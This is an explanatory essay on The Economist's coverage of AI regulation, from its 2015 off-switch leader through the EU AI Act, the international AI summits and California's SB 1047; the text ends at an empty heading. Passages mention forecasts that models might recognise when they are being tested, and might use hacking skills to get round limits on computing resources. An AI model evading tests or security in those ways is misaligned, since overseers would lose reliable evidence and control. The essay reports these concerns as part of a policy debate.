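# The Economist on AI regulation: the EU AI Act, the Bletchley summit and US policy

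## What is The Economist's outlook, and what AI rules did it first ask for?

The Economist is a British weekly with a liberal, free-market outlook, and since 2023 its unsigned editorials have argued about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). They have covered the European Union's AI Act, the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and American federal and state policy. The paper prides itself on its readers in "the corridors of power", which is one reason its views matter.

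### A liberal paper without bylines

James Wilson, a Scottish hatmaker, founded The Economist in 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, tariffs that made grain and bread expensive in Britain. Parliament repealed them three years later, and the paper carried on as a general political and business weekly. On its *About us* page, The Economist lists free trade, internationalism and "minimum interference by government" as beliefs it has never abandoned. In 2018 it had a circulation of 1.5m, and 57% of its subscribers lived in the United States and Canada, so American policy was domestic news for many of them.

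In its account of its own politics, The Economist holds that the state needs "an excellent reason" before it takes away anyone's wealth or power. This preference for minimum interference puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule, but still allows one where markets fail. For example, Ben Jackson writes in Boston Review that the financial crises of the 1860s led Walter Bagehot, who edited the paper from 1861 to 1877, to campaign for the Bank of England to act as lender of last resort.

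Jackson was reviewing *Liberalism at Large*, a critical history of the paper by Alexander Zevin, a historian and an editor of New Left Review. In an excerpt from the book, Zevin (2021) treats The Economist as the "dominant stream" of liberalism and uses its back issues to study how liberals dealt with democracy, empire and finance, questions that classical liberalism had not settled. In *Pretend You Are God*, published in Liberal Currents, a liberal and longtime subscriber sums up the faults Zevin finds as imperialism, resistance to democracy and financial capitalism. These criticisms don't concern technology, but Jackson's own reading of the evidence is more relevant to AI. Jackson thinks that on domestic policy the paper has "repeatedly reflected prevailing orthodoxies rather than challenging them". It gave Keynesian ideas a qualified welcome in the 1930s and 1940s, held out against monetarism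 at first, and then became one of Margaret Thatcher's staunchest allies in the press. Readers of its AI editorials therefore have reason to check what governments already thought when each one was published.

Almost nothing in The Economist is signed, so it matters what kind of article one is reading. A *leader* is an unsigned editorial that states the paper's own opinion. Staff debate leaders every week in meetings open to all of them. *News articles* and *briefings* are also unsigned, and they may lean one way without being the paper's formal opinion. The distinction is not strict, since The Economist itself describes its stories as a blend of news and analysis "incorporating The Economist's perspective". *Guest essays* are signed by outsiders and appear in a section named By Invitation. In The Economist's newsletter *Vladimir Putin is losing his grip on Russia* (2026), the section's editor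 counts the president of Argentina and a founder of Iran's Revolutionary Guards among the year's contributors, so publication there is clearly not an endorsement.

In April 2023 two AI experts, Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" body to find ways of governing AI. They made the proposal in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, and it was theirs, not The Economist's. Marcus later quoted the passage in Communications of the ACM.

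The company has also had a link to the industry through Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who joined its board in 2019 and was still a director in October 2021. The board runs the business, while separate trustees hold shares that exist to protect editorial independence and must approve the choice of editor. Suleyman's role is not evidence that anyone pressured the editorial writers.

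### An off-switch in 2015

The Economist asked for AI rules well before ChatGPT. In *The dawn of artificial intelligence*, a leader of May 9th 2015, it discussed warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. It thought machines with interests of their own were "still a very long way off" and perhaps impossible, but wanted societies to plan for them anyway. It argued that societies already use civilian oversight, regulation and transparency to keep bureaucracies, markets and armies in check, and that these also have superhuman capacities and interests that diverge from those of ordinary people. It therefore wanted AI systems to be open to scrutiny. It also wanted them to have an off-switch, because designers cannot foresee every circumstance.

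Calum Chace, a writer on AI, called the comparison outlandish in *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*. Chace did not explain why, but one possible objection is that armies and bureaucracies consist of people, whom a government can persuade, dismiss or jail. A blogger on technology policy complained in *AI regulation* (2015) that the leader did not try to define what regulation would look like or how it would work in practice. That complaint seems right, since The Economist had named two requirements but no way of enforcing them.

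### The case against a pause

In its 2015 leader, The Economist had framed the question as "how to worry wisely", and eight years later it used the phrase in a headline. *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (2023), a leader published on April 22nd, responded to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The systems it targeted are now called *frontier models*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

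The Economist acknowledged the danger, citing a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which 48% gave a probability of 10% or more to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Another 25% put the risk at zero, and the median answer was 5%. Katja Grace (2022) published these figures in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* for AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey. The Economist left out the results of two further questions, which Grace had added because she found "extremely bad" ambiguous. They asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median probability was 5% for such an outcome from AI advances in general and 10% for one from humans failing to control AI. This is odd because the second outcome is part of the first, and Grace guessed that different people had answered the two questions.

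So vague wording had not inflated the 5%. But the answers did vary with the question. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported that 38% of respondents in a follow-up survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When the question named extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% put the chance above 10%, depending on the phrasing. Such figures measure the risk poorly and are better evidence that the people building the technology disagreed about it.

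One reason The Economist gave for opposing a pause was that experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field "compared with other forecasters". A news article in the same issue, *How generative models could go wrong*, gave the evidence for this. Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock had asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in prediction, how likely AI was to leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median expert answered 3.9% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The article suggested that people who think AI is very important are more likely to make a career of it, and that experts are less sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

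A tenfold gap between two groups does not show which is wrong, so the word "overstate" assumes the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 of 172 questions settled so far, shows that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. Across four AI benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, against the experts' 24.6%. They had put 2.3% on AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July; the experts had said 8.6%. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about extinction. The Economist's general claim about experts may still be true, but nobody can now support it by assuming that the superforecasters understood AI better. Even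 the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one chance in 260 that nearly everyone dies, which a liberal might accept as an excellent reason to act.

The Economist also objected that the scenarios of catastrophe involved "a huge amount of guesswork, and a leap from today's technology". Guesswork is a permanent feature of the subject, but the size of the leap depends on the technology, and the paper was measuring from the models of April 2023, when its news article reported that few researchers thought a threatening superintelligence was close. By July 2026, in the leader *America should not imprison frontier AI*, The Economist was calling Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "extraordinarily good hackers" and granting that AI might yet cause a calamity. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, went further in a letter to the paper that spring. Krueger (2026) wrote that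 Anthropic was handing AI research over to such systems in the hope of a loop of self-improvement. The 2023 article had anticipated that loop and reported that the economist Matt Clancy doubted it, because even if machines did 99% of the research, the part left to humans would slow everything down. Better models do not refute this argument about bottlenecks until the human share reaches zero.

The Economist also pointed to physical limits. Many of the scenarios, it wrote, imagine an AI with unfettered access to energy, money and computing power, which were "real constraints today" and which people could deny to a rogue system later. This premise depended more than any other in the leader on when it was written. A model that is good at breaking into computers can gain access to other people's computing power, and perhaps their money, so denying it these resources now depends on security it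 may be able to defeat. The limit still holds for training a new frontier model, which takes an enormous amount of hardware. But it never did much to restrain human misuse. The news article said that models might one day design dangerous biochemicals, and noted that academics had built Alpaca, a chatbot on top of Meta's LLaMA model, for less than $600. It warned that people could retrain future "open-source" models to be unsafe and pass them on. The more exact term is *open-weight model*, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it.

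The Economist's remaining objection, made in one sentence and without argument, was that a pause would be "unenforceable". The letter's organisers offered little argument against this. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not describe a method of verification, although the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* did answer that it would bind only "a very small pool of actors". Whether anyone can enforce a pause depends largely on the size of that pool. It has probably grown, which strengthens The Economist's case, since by 2026 the paper was writing about free Chinese models catching up with American ones.

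The Economist also took a swipe at Musk, who had signed the letter while launching his own AI firm and so had "an interest in his rivals downing tools". That adds little, because Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both eminent AI researchers, signed it too.

### "Closest to the mark"

The Economist therefore concluded that heavy regulation, or a pause, would be an over-reaction. It still thought regulation was necessary, "but for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", citing bias, privacy and intellectual property.

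It then arranged governments by strictness. Britain was at the lenient end with *light-touch regulation*, which meant applying existing laws to AI without new rules or a new regulator, in the hope of attracting investment. America's approach was similar, though Joe Biden's administration had begun asking the public what a rulebook might contain. The EU's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk, required more monitoring and disclosure for riskier uses, and banned some uses altogether. Some people wanted governments to go further and treat AI like medicines, with a dedicated regulator and approval before release. China already required registration and a security review, but The Economist suspected that the motive was more political than safety-related, because AI output had to reflect socialist values.

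The Economist's position was closer to the EU's than to Britain's. It thought Britain's light-touch approach was "unlikely to be enough", because a technology as important as cars, planes and medicines would need new rules, as they had. It called the EU's model "closest to the mark", although it found the classification "overwrought" and thought a law based on principles would be more flexible. This position does not fit the "reverence for neoliberal dogma" that the economist Brad DeLong (2023) attacked the paper for in the same month. DeLong was writing about its view of the American economy.

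When The Economist rejected a "light touch" in 2023, it meant a policy of no new rules at all. The phrase has since shifted, which makes that verdict easy to misquote. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) uses it for an alternative to doing nothing.

Its own programme came in stages:

- **At once:** firms would have to disclose how they train their systems, how the systems operate and how the firms monitor them. They would also have to submit to inspections.
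- **Later, if necessary:** tighter rules, and perhaps a dedicated regulator.
- **If "plausible evidence" of existential risk emerged:** treaties between governments, similar to those on nuclear weapons.
- **To watch for that evidence:** possibly a public research body modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which would also study AI safety and ethics.

The research body fits the paper's liberalism best. The Economist argued for it because companies lack the incentive to invest as much in safety as society might wish, an ordinary market failure. Marcus had already proposed such a body, a CERN for AI, in 2017.

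The Economist's programme had more in common with the open letter than the argument over the pause suggests. The letter's signatories also wanted auditing, a regulator and public money for safety research. But they wanted the regulator straight away, and they asked for legal liability for harm and official tracking of large pools of computing power, neither of which the paper mentioned. The two sides disagreed about the pause itself and about how much should wait for evidence. The institute has since hardened its demands. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed its later call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

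The Economist's comparison of AI with planes and medicines supports stricter rules than the paper asked for. Regulators must approve both products before anyone may sell them. The paper used the two industries to argue that AI needed rules, and it borrowed disclosure and inspection from them. But it attributed the idea of approval before release to people who wanted "an even sterner approach", and did not explain why AI should not need such approval too.

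Starting with modest rules and tightening them as evidence comes in is a general answer to uncertainty, and it has not dated as the remarks about energy and money have. But it works only if the evidence arrives in time and somebody recognises it. The Economist did not say what would count as plausible evidence or who would judge. In its own news article, Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, expected screening before launch to get harder as systems improved. Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to a group that had tested GPT-4, thought models might learn to recognise when someone was testing them. If they are right, inspections will reveal less about models as the need for that information grows. The case for a pause is strongest for people who do not expect clear and early warnings, while those who do can accept the paper's timetable.

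The Economist has moved on from the mundane reasons. In an April 2026 leader, excerpted in Political Wire's *America Wakes Up to AI's Dangerous Power* (2026), it called laissez-faire "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise", citing voters' resentment and a threat to America's national security.

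## How did it judge the Bletchley summit, its successors and the EU's AI Act?

In its April 2023 leader, The Economist left international treaties for later and called the EU's draft AI law "closest to the mark". By the end of that year Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit, where governments discussed the dangers of AI, and EU negotiators had agreed on their law. The paper expected little from the summit, and the result roughly matched its expectations. It was lukewarm about the law, and by 2026 one of its news articles listed the AI rules among the red tape that held Europe back.

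### "A conversation" at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit met on November 1st and 2nd 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre north of London. About 100 politicians and technology executives attended. GZERO Media (2023) listed Kamala Harris, then America's vice-president, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman among them. According to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, 28 countries signed the summit's declaration. It said that AI could do good, but warned that frontier models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

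Britain did not seek binding rules. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, wanted governments to understand AI before they regulated it. The summit's practical results were that Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair an international report on the state of AI science, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed to give deeper access to their models so governments could help test them before release.

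The Economist had set out its expectations a few days earlier in a news article, *The world wants to regulate AI, but does not quite know how* (2023). It thought the incentives to cooperate were unusually strong. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, cross borders easily and some run on a laptop, so strict rules in one country achieve little if its neighbours have none. Governments were also competing to write the rules first. The EU hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which firms everywhere follow European rules so they can sell to Europeans, and the White House hoped to prevent one. Even the model-makers were lobbying for regulation, and The Economist attributed this to their fear that competition would push them into releasing dangerous models. During the summit, Platformer considered a less flattering theory, that regulation would benefit only the biggest firms, though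 it did not accept that every safety rule was regulatory capture.

Governments did not agree on what the problem was. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told The Economist that there was nothing "approaching consensus". *The world wants to regulate AI, but does not quite know how* described three debates, the first over what to fear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the Senate that within a few years models could supply all the information needed to build bioweapons. Gary Marcus was more worried about fluent falsehoods, and had shown senators a convincing news story, written by GPT-4, about extraterrestrials manipulating Congress. Nobody could settle the matter by testing, because evaluations of what a model can do were still "more art than science".

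Technology firms and the European Parliament also disagreed about what to regulate. The firms mostly wanted governments to scrutinise only frontier models, and Microsoft proposed licences for models above a certain level of performance. Most firms also preferred rules on uses, strict for health care and light for office software, partly because existing laws would then nearly suffice. The Parliament wanted to go further and make developers test their language models for effects on everything from health to human rights, regardless of how the models were used. Governments disagreed about enforcement too. America and Britain trusted their existing agencies to do most of it, while the EU wanted a new body.

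One of the summit's organisers called it "a conversation", and The Economist judged it by that standard. It said the summit would be a success if the leaders endorsed the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI firms, recommended an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the UN, or made Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce global. The summit produced something close to all of these. Bengio's report resembled the work of the IPCC, the testing agreement resembled the commitments, and within a year America and Britain both had AI-safety institutes, with Japan and Singapore planning their own. The forecast was good but easy to fulfil, because none of these steps required anyone to resolve the three debates.

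### From catastrophe to present harms

In August 2024 The Economist welcomed regulators' growing attention to existing harms in a leader, *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good*. It accompanied *AI needs regulation, but what kind, and how much?*, the last in a series of explainers on AI. The explainer described a backlash against the attention that the Bletchley summit had given to catastrophe. Critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whom it placed in an "AI ethics" camp, wanted governments to deal with harms AI was already causing. For example, one system for scanning CVs had favoured men even when it could not see names or genders. When leaders met again in Seoul in May 2024, they talked less about distant dangers and more about problems like these.

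The leader called the shift "a good thing". It argued that existential risk is hard to quantify and therefore hard to legislate against, though specific safety rules might be needed "in time". The Economist had taken the same position in April 2023, and it still depended on evidence arriving early enough. A danger that is hard to measure may still be large, and Bletchley's testing agreement, one source of better measurements, was voluntary.

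The leader also made a stronger claim, that it was "hard to see" how a large model could cause death or physical destruction, because nuclear and biological weapons require tightly controlled tools and materials. But it had just listed cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure among the catastrophes that people feared, and those require no controlled materials. The paper undercut its own claim in less than two years. By July 2026 it was describing the latest models as exceptionally good hackers.

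The explainer predicted that talk of present harms would continue at the next summit, in France, "if it is still called that". The French did change the name, calling their February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The rest of the forecast was half right. Safety did recede, but DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) found that competition and economic growth had taken its place. CSIS complained in *France's AI Action Summit* that leaders preferred to talk about accelerating progress although the risks had grown, and noted that Amodei had called the event a "missed opportunity".

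The AI-ethics camp got some of its language into the Paris summit's final statement, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025) counted 60 signatories, but America and Britain refused to sign. ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) reported that the Americans would not accept even an acknowledgement that countries needed to cooperate on governing AI, and called on Europe to respond by setting the standard itself.

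India held the next summit in Delhi in February 2026, under the theme "AI for All". Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, put attendance at about 300,000, with delegations from more than 80 countries. Forster (2026), reporting for the news agency AFP, wrote that Guterres promoted a UN panel that would work towards "science-led governance", while the American delegation warned against centralised control.

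### Three initiatives that did not merge

The boldest prediction in The Economist's 2024 explainer was that three attempts to write global rules would "probably converge" and give rise to a new international organisation. The first consisted of the summits and the national safety institutes. The second was the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 club of rich democracies had started in 2023 and the OECD, a larger club, was increasingly taking over. The third was the UN's.

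People disagreed about what that organisation should look like. OpenAI wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. Microsoft preferred something milder, like the body that sets rules for civil aviation. Academics wanted a CERN for AI, which The Economist had suggested in 2023, and the EU supported something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a compromise.

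Two years later the initiatives were still separate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the meetings of that June and July. The G7 leaders invited AI executives to lunch at Évian in France, but their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process. In Geneva the UN held the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states and had a mandate for only one more session.

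A new organisation is taking shape, but it came from none of the three. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed a year earlier. America has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on secure supply chains for chips and AI and had 24 signatories after its June summit. In October 2023 The Economist had defended Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley, arguing that no regime could be truly global without it. That argument has held up better than the prediction of a merger, which underestimated the rivalry between America and China, the two countries that matter most.

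The compromise modelled on the IPCC has come closest to being realised. The UN now has a 40-member scientific panel, with Bengio as a co-chair, which like the IPCC reviews the evidence without telling governments what to do. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a discussion they organised saw the various forums converging on the risks, thanks partly to the panel's report and to the separate International AI Safety Report. There has been no such convergence on who makes the rules. In its first report, the panel also argues that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. That is a difficulty for The Economist's own approach of waiting for evidence.

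### What the AI Act requires

Unlike the summits' declarations, the EU's AI Act is a law with penalties. The final version kept the draft's ranking of uses by risk, in four levels. The examples here are from *AI governance*, an online guide.

| Level of risk | Example | What the Act imposes |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour | A ban |
| High | Hiring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring |
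| Limited | Chatbots | A duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Essentially nothing |

The AI Act can allow one use of AI in a field and ban another. In The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Nicoletta Rangone gives the example of schools, where software that personalises teaching according to pupils' results is legal but high-risk, whereas software that infers pupils' emotions is illegal.

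The Economist also tended to leave out the exceptions to the Act's bans. In its August 2024 leader it said the Act would ban police from using live facial recognition, and in the explainer it described real-time recognition in public spaces as "banned outright", but the Act allows narrow exceptions for law enforcement. The leader also listed emotion recognition as banned, but European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, complains in *AI Omnibus deal* that the law still permits its use on migrants.

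General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules. According to Global Relay's *Safety vs innovation?*, the duties depend on whether a model poses a "systemic risk". Developers of the most powerful models must assess the risks and take steps to reduce them. A new AI Office in Brussels supervises these firms. The maximum fine under the Act is €35m or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

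### From "mixed bag" to "restrictive rules"

In September 2023, before the Act was finished, The Economist argued in *Why the EU will not remain the world's digital über-regulator* (2023) that the Brussels effect would be weaker for AI than it had been for privacy. It reasoned that writing the rules matters less when great powers are rivals, that America was building an alternative out of voluntary commitments, and that Europe had little AI industry of its own. In 2022, 54% of the people building AI models were American and only 3% were German, the highest share of any EU country. Private investment in AI between 2013 and 2022 came to $249bn in America and $7bn in Germany. The Economist advised the EU to complete the single digital market, so that startups could sell across the bloc more easily, and to get ordinary businesses to use AI.

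Negotiators agreed on the Act in the early hours of December 9th 2023, after nearly 40 hours of talks. The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation* called the result "a bit of a mixed bag" in its subtitle. But it praised the lawmakers' stamina and described the preparation as "one of the most diligent lawmaking processes ever". Public consultations began in 2018, a group of 52 experts advised the European Commission, and 1,250 groups and individuals commented on a white paper in 2020.

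That compliment fits only part of the law. According to Silicon Continent's critical account, *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, national governments were a week from finalising their draft when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Lawmakers then added a section on general-purpose models to the nearly finished text and left the risk categories unchanged. So the careful work went into rules for AI with a known purpose, such as scanning CVs, while lawmakers had about a year to settle the rules for models that can be used for many purposes.

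In the August 2024 explainer, The Economist placed Europe "somewhere in the middle" between American self-regulation and Chinese control, and described the Act as "mostly a product-safety document". This is a fair description of how the law works, since it attaches duties to products according to the danger they pose, but it describes the law's purpose less well. EDRi argues that lawmakers wrote a single law for all sectors because the harms of AI "do not fit neatly into product safety boxes". For example, a machine that sets the pace of work in a factory may be physically safe but still unfair to workers.

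The explainer also said that the Act had "cemented" the EU's role in setting global digital standards. The paper had predicted the opposite eleven months earlier, and that prediction has been more accurate. In May 2026, *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business* (Newman, 2026) described the Act as a law that was supposed to inspire the world but had instead become a target of the EU's own campaign to simplify its rules.

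The paper also published harsher criticism from outside. In a guest essay in 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Daniel Ek, then the head of Spotify, argued that regulatory uncertainty was denying Europeans the latest technology. Both had products to sell. The Economist's August leader mentioned the essay in brackets and drew a milder conclusion, that some existing rules would need clarifying. The uncertainty was about using personal data, which is mainly a matter for Europe's privacy law rather than the AI Act. But the complaint still counts against the paper's suggestion in 2023 that a law based on principles would be better than the Act's elaborate categories, because broad principles, though more flexible, leave firms unsure for longer about what is legal.

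### The postponement

The Act came into force on August 1st 2024, with most of the high-risk duties due two years later. According to MacCarthy and Propp (2025), EU officials had believed that stable digital rules would encourage growth, but began to doubt this after Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported in 2024 on Europe's weak competitiveness. In *Europe is set to start cutting red tape lightly* (2025), The Economist observed that the EU was amending some laws so new that they had "not yet fully entered into force". The AI Act was not one of those laws, but the European Commission soon proposed amending it too, as part of the Digital Omnibus of November 19th 2025. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* quotes the claim that this package would "save billions for businesses and boost innovation".

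The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI part by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026 (Fudan University, 2026), but talks with national governments broke down on April 28th. The Economist reported the breakdown with some dismay in *The EU wants to unshackle its economy. For real this time* (2026), a news article of May 4th, warning that a "critical industry of the future" might be stuck with "restrictive rules". The negotiators reached a deal three days after the article appeared.

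The Economist's leader *Europe is unshackling business. But not enough* (2026), published on the day of the deal, backed the whole series of ten omnibus bills and concluded that Europeans needed to "simplify and deregulate". It does not name the AI Act, so it commits the paper to the campaign but not to any particular change in the AI rules. The phrase "restrictive rules" comes from the paper's news reporting.

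The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27th 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. Its main purpose was to postpone them, as the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* noted. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2nd 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2nd 2028. Other parts of the Act went ahead, including transparency rules that began to apply on August 2nd 2026. The amending law also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child abuse. It moved AI in machinery towards separate rules for that industry, and reduced the information that firms must put in a public database when they decide that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk.

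Defenders of the Act object to both the delay and the reasons for it. EDRi points out that police forces, employers and migration authorities already use AI, so people will go without the promised protections for longer. It also fears a precedent, because companies now know they can get a law they dislike reopened before it applies. Bruegel's *The European Commission's Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth* (2025) argued that the changes would endanger fundamental rights without making Europe more competitive. TNW's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* argued that a weaker AI Act does not persuade a Dutch pension fund to invest in startups or give an Estonian firm easy access to Portuguese customers.

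The Economist agrees with much of that diagnosis. Its May leader also called for more capital for startups and for markets that work across borders. Its figures from 2023 support the defenders' case, because they show that the gap in investment had opened by 2022, two years before the Act became law. The Act therefore cannot have contributed to the gap opening, though older rules such as the EU's privacy regulation may have.

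The evidence for deregulation in the May articles is similarly general. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, estimated that paperwork costs European firms €150bn a year, but that figure covers every kind of rule and was produced before the AI Act's high-risk duties began. The Ifo institute in Munich studied 27 cases of cutting bureaucracy around the world and found an average gain of 4.6% in GDP per person, but those cases date from 2006 to 2020. Both figures support the paper's wider campaign but provide little evidence of what AI rules cost or prevent.

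The complaint that the Act is too complicated has broader support. Rangone, who takes the protection of rights seriously, counts more than 1,000 recitals, articles and annexes, and doubts that fixed categories can keep up with new uses. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, notes that large companies can most easily absorb the cost of compliance, which ought to trouble The Economist, since it favours competition. But postponing the duties leaves the complexity in place. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), which criticises the high-risk rules as excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Rewriting the law months before it applied also created uncertainty, as Rangone had warned, and firms that had prepared for August 2026 now have to plan around a different law.

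## How has it covered American policy, from Biden's order to Trump's permissions?

Between 2023 and 2026 America's federal government went from asking AI firms for test results to telling them who could use their models. In 2024 The Economist opposed a Californian safety bill because it thought the danger was fanciful. By 2026 it objected more to how Donald Trump's officials were handling the danger than to the claim that the danger was real.

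### Biden's reporting rule

Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30th 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. In its 2024 explainer, *AI needs regulation, but what kind, and how much?*, The Economist called it the country's "most important legal directive" on the technology, because Congress talked about AI risks but was not about to pass a law. Any firm that used more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model had to notify the authorities and share the results of its safety tests. The government used this threshold, which only the very largest models would cross, as a rough sign that a model might threaten national security or public safety. Other developers had made voluntary commitments at most, so The Economist put America at the head of the countries that relied on self-regulation.

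The Economist described Biden's order as requiring firms to report but not to ask permission. The order therefore resembled the first stage of the paper's own programme of April 2023, which began with disclosure, though the paper had also wanted inspections.

The explainer also reported that American states were writing their own rules because they feared a re-elected Trump would scrap the order. California alone had more than 30 AI bills in the works. Trump did revoke the order, within hours of taking office on January 20th 2025.

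### The "kill switch" bill

SB 1047, the Californian bill that most alarmed technology firms, would "force AI firms to build a 'kill switch' into their systems", according to the explainer. The Economist added that fears evoked by "Terminator" featured prominently in the debate in Hollywood's home state.

*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes a narrower duty. Developers of frontier models would have needed a "shutdown capability" to disable models within their control if catastrophic harm occurred. This would have covered models a company ran on its own servers, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

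Earlier drafts were less clear. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that an amendment of June 20th limited the duty to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", but elsewhere still applied it to any "covered model". Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the clause would kill open-weight AI, since developers cannot switch off a model they have given away. Legislators removed the ambiguity in their final amendments. "Kill switch" was common shorthand, and Brookings uses it too, but The Economist left out the most important limit. Its mockery also seems inconsistent with its 2015 leader, which asked for AI systems to have an off-switch.

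Shutdown was a small part of SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100m to train with very large amounts of computing power, and models that a developer had altered at a cost of more than $10m. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, publish a safety plan with sensitive parts removed, and undergo an outside audit every year. They could choose most of the plan's details. After an amendment that Anthropic had requested, the attorney-general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Developers would not have needed the state's approval to release a model. The Economist had proposed much of this in 2023.

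Yet in its August 2024 leader, *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good*, The Economist told Gavin Newsom, California's governor, to veto the bill if it reached his desk. It liked the bill's whistleblower protections, but thought the bill rested mostly on a "quasi-religious belief" in large-scale catastrophe. It also cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng's warning that the bill would "paralyse" researchers who could not tell how to comply. It did not mention the $100m threshold, which exempted academics and small firms.

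Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, called the leader "quite bad". In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz (2024) complained that it used "quasi-religious" without argument. This is slightly unfair, since the leader did point to the controls on weapons materials, though these do not protect against the cyber-attacks that the bill also covered. Some of the people who expected trouble were worried about the near future rather than a distant apocalypse. Anthropic told Newsom that its work with biodefence and cyber experts pointed to a potential for serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. It thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. On cyber-attacks, at least, Anthropic's forecast was much better than The Economist's, since less than two years later the White House was restricting one of Anthropic's own models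 because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that rules for frontier models should be federal. Mowshowitz doubted that this was its real objection, since it supported another Californian bill, on labelling AI-generated content. Elon Musk thought the state should "probably pass" SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times agreed. Its editorial board reasoned that Washington was not going to act, which proved largely right over the next two years.

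Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29th 2024, but not for The Economist's reasons. In his veto message, reprinted on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security", and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. Mowshowitz did not believe the complaint about coverage, because Newsom had warned a few weeks earlier that the bill would have a chilling effect. A bill that also covered small firms would have been even harder for him to sign.

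Newsom's point about high-risk settings was closer to The Economist's view that legislators should deal with the harms of existing systems. Mowshowitz replied that rules on uses do little to prevent catastrophe, because people will use a capable model for anything it can do. He added that such rules grow into long lists of duties like the EU's. The Economist has since complained in its news pages about Europe's "restrictive rules", many of which are rules on uses. SB 1047 would have affected far fewer companies than the EU's rules, and The Economist, which prefers minimum interference, might have counted that in the bill's favour.

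### The laws that followed

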